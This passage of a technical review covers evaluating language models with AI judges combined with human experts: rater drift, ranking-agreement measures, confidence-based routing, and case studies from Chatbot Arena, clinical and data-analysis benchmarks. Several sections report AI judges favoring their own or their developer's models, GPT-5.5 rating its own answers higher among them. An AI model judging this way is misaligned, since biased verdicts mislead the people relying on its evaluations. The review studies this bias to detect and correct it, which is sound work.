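The margin is how far the win rate is from one half. If people prefer one model 56% of the time, the margin is 0.06 and the evaluator needs about 731 votes. If there is no clear winner after 200 votes, the evaluator can conclude only that the evaluation was too small to tell which model people prefer.

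### Whether seeing only hard cases changes the raters

Experts in a mixed evaluation may see one close comparison after another, which might lead them to exaggerate tiny differences or give up and call everything a tie. No published study appears to have tested this for comparisons of AI outputs. Google DeepMind's experiments came close to testing it, since the second-wave raters saw only low-confidence sentences and the later wave saw the full set. But the later raters also had more practice, so the difference in accuracy can't be attributed to the mix of sentences.

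Good evidence from other tasks shows that the mix of items affects raters. Epping and colleagues also ran an experiment with 290 people on a medical labeling app. A third of the images had known answers and came with feedback. The rest were unlabeled, and 20% of those showed cancerous cells. When 20% of the known images were also cancerous, individuals missed roughly 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells among the unlabeled images. When half of the known images were cancerous, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the same unlabeled images and raised more false alarms, so the two kinds of error were much more even.

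That experiment changed how common a category was, not how difficult the items were, so it can't show how a run of close comparisons would affect raters. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) suggests more broadly that an automatic system that changes the mix of items may also change how people classify borderline ones, and notes that most evaluation methods don't allow for this. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) likewise treats changes in a rater's state during the work as something to audit in preference data.

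The closest evidence on AI models concerns changes over months. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analyzed 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes comparing models whose versions hadn't changed. For the same two models, the share of votes that rejected both answers as bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Individual voters also rejected both answers more often over time, so the rise didn't come only from new people joining the site. But when voters picked a winner in 2024, they chose the stronger model as often at the end of the period as at the start.

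This suggests that comparisons hold up better than pass-or-fail judgments when standards change. But decisive votes still became rarer, so if rejections of both answers count as ties, the stronger model's win rate drifts toward 50%. Chen and colleagues also found that voters didn't become harsher right after seeing a strong model. That is mildly reassuring about short-term effects, but the check didn't cover a whole day spent on close comparisons.

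### Setting up the human ratings

Besides hiding the models' names, it seems wise not to tell experts that they were given a comparison because the AI judge was unsure, since that suggests the answer is a tie.

Hiding the judge's verdict from raters is even more important in an evaluation that corrects the judge's errors. If a rater goes along with a wrong verdict, the human and AI labels match and the error stays in the estimate. The evaluator would also overestimate the judge's accuracy, and might then lower the threshold so that the judge decides more cases.

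If experts need help checking facts, the evaluator can give them search results and quotations without the AI's conclusions. This takes time, since every form of help in the Google DeepMind study slowed raters down. An evaluator who wants comments on the judge's reasoning can ask for them after the expert records a verdict, and keep that first verdict as the label.

Mixing easy comparisons in with the close ones is a precaution against shifts in raters' standards, and it takes little extra work. An evaluation that combines an AI judge with human raters and corrects for bias already needs raters to check a random sample of the verdicts the judge was sure about, and most of those comparisons are lopsided. The evaluator only has to shuffle them in with the close ones instead of collecting them in a separate batch.

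Feedback needs more care here than with the cell images. It is useful to tell raters that an output contains a factual error, but telling them that most experts preferred the other memo teaches them to predict the majority and can hide real disagreement. It is safer to repeat a few fixed comparisons in each round without feedback and see whether the verdicts change. Chen and colleagues similarly used votes on other, unchanged models to estimate how far standards had moved. Subtracting that estimate cut the average rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

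## Whether the final model ranking matches an all-human one

A mixed evaluation can agree with experts on most comparisons and still rank the models differently. Whether the rankings match depends on which models gain from the AI judge's mistakes and on what the evaluator counts as a match.

### What counts as a match

The strictest test is whether both evaluations put the models in the same order. Kendall's tau measures how closely the two rankings agree. It is the number of pairs of models they put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings score 1, opposite rankings score −1, and unrelated rankings average 0. Spearman's correlation has the same range but compares the models' positions, so it penalizes a model that is far out of place more heavily than tau does.

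If two rankings of ten models differ only in the order of the top two, one of the 45 pairs is out of order, so Kendall's tau is (44 − 1)/45, or 0.96, and Spearman's correlation is 0.99. Swapping the bottom two instead would give the same figures. Only the first swap would matter to a company choosing one model to buy, so an evaluator should also report whether both rankings have the same top model.

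Two evaluations can also produce the same ranking but different gaps between scores. Those gaps matter to a buyer deciding whether the best model is worth a higher price.

The easiest test to pass is whether each model's rank interval in the final ranking overlaps its interval in the all-human one. Zhou and colleagues build a model's interval by counting how many other models are significantly better or worse than it. If 3 of 19 rivals are significantly better and 12 are significantly worse, the model ranks somewhere from 4th to 8th. Overlap is weak evidence of a match because an evaluation with very few votes has intervals wide enough to overlap almost any other interval.

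A perfect match is an unrealistic goal, since a second all-human evaluation wouldn't perfectly match the first. If people prefer model A to model B 51% of the time, a sample of 200 votes will put B ahead more than a third of the time.

### Why agreement doesn't settle the ranking

As in the pooling example, an agreement rate alone doesn't measure how far a judge's errors shift a win rate. In a close contest, even a few one-sided errors can change the winner. If humans prefer A to B in 55 of 100 comparisons and a judge makes six mistakes that all favor B, B wins 51 to 49 despite 94% agreement.

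Han and Kim also ranked nine models by each of their five judges' verdicts and compared these rankings with the one from users' votes. The nine models form 36 pairs. Users' votes gave a statistically clear winner in 23 of the pairs that had been compared directly.

| Judge | Kappa with voters | Kendall's tau | Pairs out of order | Clear human winners: right / wrong / undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
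| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.302 | 0.889 | 2 | 22 / 1 / 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.266 | 0.889 | 2 | 22 / 1 / 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.217 | 0.667 | 6 | 17 / 2 / 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.202 | 0.667 | 6 | 15 / 2 / 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.052 | 0.167 | 15 | 7 / 7 / 9 |

Even the best judges agreed only weakly with individual votes, but they nearly reproduced the human ranking. The two larger Claude models did worse than the cheap Haiku. This shows only that Haiku's preferences were closer to the voters', because the voters may not have picked the more correct answers.

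More verdicts would not have made the weaker judges match the human results. Han and Kim resampled up to 100 verdicts per pair and checked whether each judge settled on the human winner, using the 23 pairs in which people preferred one model by at least 60% to 40%. GPT-6 Luna failed on 16 of these pairs and Opus on 8. Haiku and Flash-Lite each needed only 25 verdicts per pair on 22 of the pairs, while eight pairs needed 50 or more human votes. An AI judge's verdicts can therefore be less noisy than human votes when its preferences match the voters'.

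Other studies also find that the ranking depends on the judge. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), three different models came first on MT-Bench depending on which of five judges did the rating, but on MindEval, four of the five judges produced identical rankings. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) ran each judge ten times on 15 head-to-head results that were expected to hold, and only eight held for every judge. Of the other seven, three failed because the judges disagreed with each other, two because a judge's result changed between runs, and two because all the judges contradicted the expected result.

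AI and human rankings can match very poorly on creative work. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025) compared AI judges' rankings of marketing ideas with those of human panels and found that Spearman correlations were typically 0.35 or lower.

### Judges that favor particular models

The best-known error of this kind is self-preference, in which a judge overrates its own outputs. Zheng and colleagues called it self-enhancement bias in 2023. In *CyclicJudge*, a Qwen model tied for first place when it was the judge, but the full panel of judges ranked it last.

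A judge can also favor other models from its own developer or from a competitor. Han and Kim found that Opus, Sonnet and Flash-Lite all rated their own developer's models more favorably than voters did, while Haiku rated its developer's models less favorably. GPT-6 Luna didn't favor OpenAI's models but strongly favored Anthropic's. A judge whose developer has no model in the ranking may therefore still favor another company's models.

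*Judging the Judges* (2026) found that the bias toward long answers varied between judges from different model families, and warns that a correction calibrated on one provider's judges may not work for another's.

### Physicians and AI judges on the same answers

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* compares an expert ranking directly with AI rankings. In the main part of the study, physicians compared pairs of answers to 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence, a clinical AI tool. The answers came from OpenEvidence and from GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, which are all general-purpose models. In all, 149 physicians took part, each rating questions in their own specialty without knowing which system had written which answer. They rated accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness. The three general-purpose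 models then judged the same pairs.

On accuracy, OpenEvidence's share of wins exceeded its share of losses by 24.7 percentage points. The same difference was −1.5 points for Claude, −2.1 for Gemini and −21.1 for GPT-5.5. The AI judges generally agreed with the physicians about the best system but ordered the others differently, and their margins were larger.

| Judge | Average Kendall's tau with physicians | Average pairs out of order, of six |
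|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.467 | 1.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.267 | 2.2 |
| Panel of AI judges | −0.067 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.200 | 3.6 |

A random order would get three of the six pairs wrong on average, so GPT-5.5's ranking was slightly worse than chance. Its preference for its own answers was strongest on accuracy and clinical utility. The physicians put GPT-5.5 last on all five qualities, so a judge that moved it to first and changed nothing else would reverse three pairs and reduce tau from 1 to 0. Combining the judges didn't fix the problem, since the panel did worse than either Gemini or Claude alone.

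These correlations probably make the AI judges look worse than they were. The physicians rated Claude and Gemini almost equally accurate, so the order of those two was close to random, but with only four systems, reversing that one pair lowers tau by a third of a point. The physicians also agreed only modestly with each other, with weighted kappas between 0.09 and 0.38. The judges ran with minimal reasoning and no examples, so a setup with more of either might have improved their results.

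Some of GPT-5.5's apparent self-preference could also come from a difference in how it and the physicians judge short answers. Its answers were shorter in 83.4% of its comparisons, and physicians rated every system as more accurate when its answer was longer. A judge that penalized short answers less than the physicians did would rate GPT-5.5's answers higher than they did, regardless of which model wrote them.

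The physicians' first choice also warrants caution. OpenEvidence helped plan the data collection, ran the survey and paid the participants. Only 149 of the 12,000 physicians it emailed completed the evaluation, and those with OpenEvidence accounts favored its answers more strongly. But the researchers weren't affiliated with the company and analyzed the results without knowing which system was which.

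### The right order with the wrong gaps

In *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), an AI judge ranked six models in the same order as human experts did. The experts were 47 business professionals who wrote 413 decision tasks based on cases they had worked on, then spent more than 4,000 hours grading the models' answers. The judge, DeepSeek v4-Pro, graded the same answers and was not one of the six models.

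However, the AI judge exaggerated the differences between models. On a five-point scale, the experts gave the best model, Fable 5, an average of 4.14 and the worst, Mistral Large, 3.04. The AI judge gave them 4.54 and 2.72, which widened the gap from 1.10 points to 1.82.

This order was unusually easy to recover. Two experts ranking the same six answers often disagreed, with an average tau between 0.34 and 0.43, but the models were far enough apart that about 100 tasks would typically have separated each one from the next. A judge that gets such a ranking right might still misrank models that are nearly tied.

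A mixed evaluation can also widen the gaps between models if its AI judge always picks the output most experts prefer. Suppose the judge decides 60 of 100 comparisons between models A and B, and 90% of experts would prefer A's output in each of those 60. Experts decide the other 40 and choose A in 22. A ends up with 82 wins, compared with about 76 if experts had decided all 100, and its lead on the usual leaderboard scale grows from about 200 points to about 263.

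### Users and AI judges on DSArena

The DSArena study by Sun and colleagues shows how differences in taste can change a ranking. They fitted separate Bradley–Terry leaderboards to the human votes and to three AI judges' verdicts on the same 500 comparisons of data analyses.

| Judge | Agreement with human votes | Spearman correlation with human ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 67.2% | 0.643 |
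| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 66.6% | 0.538 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.2% | 0.455 |

The agreement rates are within one percentage point of each other, but the rank correlations differ widely, so the agreement rate would have been a poor predictor of the rank correlation.

Besides preferring more figures, users chose the report with more pages in 68.9% of cases, compared with an average of 57.6% for the judges. Users also chose the faster analysis more often than the judges did (37.4% against 31.1%). The judges more often chose the analysis that had generated more files (71.7% against 64.9%), and they gave more weight to validation and statistical support in their explanations. In one comparison of survival analyses, the user preferred the report by Claude Opus 4.6-Thinking. All three judges preferred GPT-5.6 Terra's report, and two cited its better handling of incomplete follow-up data, even though the other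 report had better charts.

Such preferences don't affect every model equally. Claude Opus 5 ranked first among votes for which users gave "better charts" or "more complete" as a reason, while GPT-5.6 Sol ranked first among votes that cited accuracy. A judge that gives less weight to charts and more to accuracy would therefore tend to raise GPT-5.6 Sol relative to Claude Opus 5, and those two models hold the top places on the human leaderboard.

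Some of the mismatch is probably noise. With 12 models and 500 comparisons, each model appeared only about 83 times on average, and only one user voted on each comparison. A second set of users would also have produced a somewhat different ranking.

### Why comparing models is harder than scoring one

As with screening, a judge whose errors differ between two models can reverse their order, even if each score is roughly right. Suppose experts would accept 60% of model A's outputs and 57% of model B's, and a judge passes 90% of the good outputs from both. If it also wrongly passes 20% of A's bad outputs and 30% of B's, A scores 62% and B scores 64.2%. Each score is within about 7 points of the experts' acceptance rate, which might be accurate enough to describe either model roughly, but the scores rank B above A when experts would rank A above B.

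*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* found this problem even where the judges seemed to treat two models similarly. Gemma 3 12B was 0.3 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B on mathematics questions, but two AI judges scored it 4.6 and 3.8 points lower, and both confidence intervals excluded zero. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates widened those deficits to 8.9 and 5.7 points. PPI++, with separate human labels for each model, gave deficits of less than one point and intervals that contained the true difference.

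The study recommends measuring the judge's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 for each model and reporting the difference between models with a confidence interval. An interval that excludes zero is a strong warning against using the same correction across models, but one that includes zero doesn't prove that sharing is safe, because the interval included zero for both judges in the mathematics test.

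### Placing a new model without human votes

The method by Zhou and colleagues for ranking a new model before any human has rated it rests on this formula:

P(judge prefers new model) = 1 / (1 + e^(−[c × (new score − old score) + h]))

Here c is how strongly the judge responds to differences in human scores, and h is its bias due to features such as length. With c = 1 and h = 0, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula for human votes.

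Suppose a judge prefers the new model to an old one 75% of the time, so the value inside the square brackets is about 1.1. Without correction, that is a lead of about 191 leaderboard points. If older comparisons show that c is 1.5 and that the new model's longer answers add 0.5, the human score difference is (1.1 − 0.5)/1.5 = 0.4, and the lead is only about 69 points.

Zhou and colleagues tested ANCHOR on 20 Chatbot Arena models. They treated each model in turn as new, hid its human votes and used seven AI judges to place it among the other 19. ANCHOR's placements differed from the human-vote ranking by an average of 0.55 places, compared with 0.85 for the next best method. Its typical score error was about 32 leaderboard points, compared with about 50 for the best alternative.

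However, its stated uncertainty was too small. The nominal 95% intervals contained the human score for only 14 of the 20 models, partly because the intervals didn't account for uncertainty in the human scores, which were also estimates.

A model's exact rank is hard to recover when its neighbors have similar scores. In simulations, ANCHOR gave the new model the correct rank 40.6% of the time when neighboring models were about 17 leaderboard points apart, and 85% of the time when they were about 69 points apart. In another simulation, the researchers left the judges' preferences about length out of the statistical model, and the new AI model could then be ranked incorrectly even though the overall rank correlation remained high.

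AI verdicts are also more useful for testing whether two models are equal than for estimating how far apart they are. The formula would predict the same verdicts if every human score difference were twice as large and the judge half as sensitive to it, and only human votes can distinguish the two cases. Extra AI verdicts therefore can't overcome uncertainty in the human scores when an evaluator estimates the gap between a new model and an old one, though they can keep improving a test of whether the two are equal.

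### When only confident verdicts stand

In all these studies, the AI judge decides every comparison, while a mixed evaluation gives it only those where its confidence appears high. Experts decide the rest, which should correct many of the judge's errors on closely matched outputs. It won't correct favoritism in comparisons where the judge's confidence is high.

Han and Kim counted inconsistent verdicts as ties, which give half a win to each model, so the order of a judge's ranking came only from its consistent verdicts. GPT-6 Luna's consistent verdicts put 15 of the 36 pairs out of order. If an evaluator kept those verdicts and sent the rest to people, GPT-6 Luna would still decide about 78% of the comparisons. Human votes on the other 22% would improve the ranking but might not fix it.

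A unanimous panel of AI judges would not be a reliable safeguard either. Han and Kim cite an Arena team analysis in which twelve models judged 1,460 comparisons. When all twelve chose the same answer, the human voter agreed only 60.6% of the time, though some of those voters may have made odd choices.

A threshold calibrated on human labels would probably reject most verdicts from a judge as poor as GPT-6 Luna, since few would meet a strict agreement target. It also limits how much a better judge's errors can distort the results. By the pooling formula, the shift in a model's win rate can't exceed coverage multiplied by the judge's disagreement rate. In Jung and colleagues' test with unseen models, a 90% agreement target gave 31.8% coverage, so the shift could be at most 3.2 percentage points. A head-to-head lead of more than about 22 leaderboard points would survive even if every error favored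 the weaker model. With an 80% target and 72.1% coverage, the shift could reach 14.4 percentage points, and only leads above about 103 leaderboard points would be sure to survive.

Those limits don't hold for a pair of models if the judge misses its overall target on that pair. This could easily happen with a judge that favors its own developer's models.

An evaluator could send every comparison involving the judge's own developer to people, but this can be expensive. If three of ten models come from that developer, at least one of them appears in 24 of the 45 possible pairs. In Han and Kim's data, such comparisons made up 31% to 63% of the total, depending on the judge. Sending these comparisons to a judge from another developer would be cheaper, as long as the evaluator also checks that judge for favoritism.

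The random human checks used to correct the judge can reveal favoritism if the evaluator breaks them down by model. If experts check 100 accepted verdicts involving one model and disagree with 10, the estimated net error for or against that model has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. With 60% coverage, this translates to a standard error of about 1.9 points in the model's win rate. A sample of this size can detect strong favoritism but not a slight bias between two nearly tied models.

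#### Mixing raters who notice different things

Pooling expert and AI verdicts can also produce a clear but misleading winner when the two kinds of rater respond to different qualities. *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two pieces of code. Output A is correct but terse, and output B is polished but has a fatal bug. A coding expert prefers A 62% of the time, while two general-purpose judges each prefer it 15% of the time. Pooling the three equally gives A a win rate of 31%, and collecting more verdicts makes this wrong result look more certain.

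With one expert and one such judge, the expert would have to decide more than 74% of the comparisons for A to rank higher, assuming that their preferences don't depend on which comparisons each one gets. Yu and colleagues instead estimate a shared ranking and how each judge departs from it, so the evaluator can see that the expert and the other judges disagree. The evaluator still has to decide whose ranking matters, and in a mixed evaluation the experts' ranking does.

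### Direct tests of a mixed ranking

The most direct test would be to take comparisons that people have already fully labeled, replace the human labels with an AI judge's verdicts wherever the judge is confident, and compare the resulting ranking with the all-human one. No published study appears to have done this. Jung and colleagues routed comparisons by confidence but measured agreement on individual verdicts rather than on rankings. Lai and colleagues compared rankings in their video experiment, but they used the judge for screening and had people score the outputs one at a time.

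Lee and colleagues' Chatbot Arena study is the closest test on human preferences. The judge's raw verdicts could put the models in the wrong order, and correcting them with human votes on 10% of the comparisons brought the ranking closer to the human one. Both results held with GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 as judges. These results support correcting a judge with human labels on randomly chosen comparisons, but they don't show whether sending the hard comparisons to people gives a better ranking.

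Researchers could run a first version of the missing test without collecting new votes. Han and Kim have released their judges' verdicts in both orders, so researchers could use the human vote wherever a judge was inconsistent and then refit the ranking. The clinical study's ratings are also public. Its judges used a five-point scale, so researchers could repeat the judges' ratings and keep only the "much better" verdicts.

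A fair test would also compare the mixed ranking with one based on the same number of human votes alone. Suppose two evenly matched models have 121 comparisons, about the average per pair in Han and Kim's data, and routing sends 37% of them to people. A random 37% of the human votes would typically miss the full human win rate by about 6 percentage points. The mixed evaluation is more accurate if the judge's bias shifts the win rate by less than that. With ten times as many comparisons, the sampling error falls to about 2 points, while the judge's bias stays the same. A mixed evaluation that doesn't correct for this bias is therefore most useful when human votes are scarce, and a large evaluation may get closer to the full human ranking by ignoring the judge.
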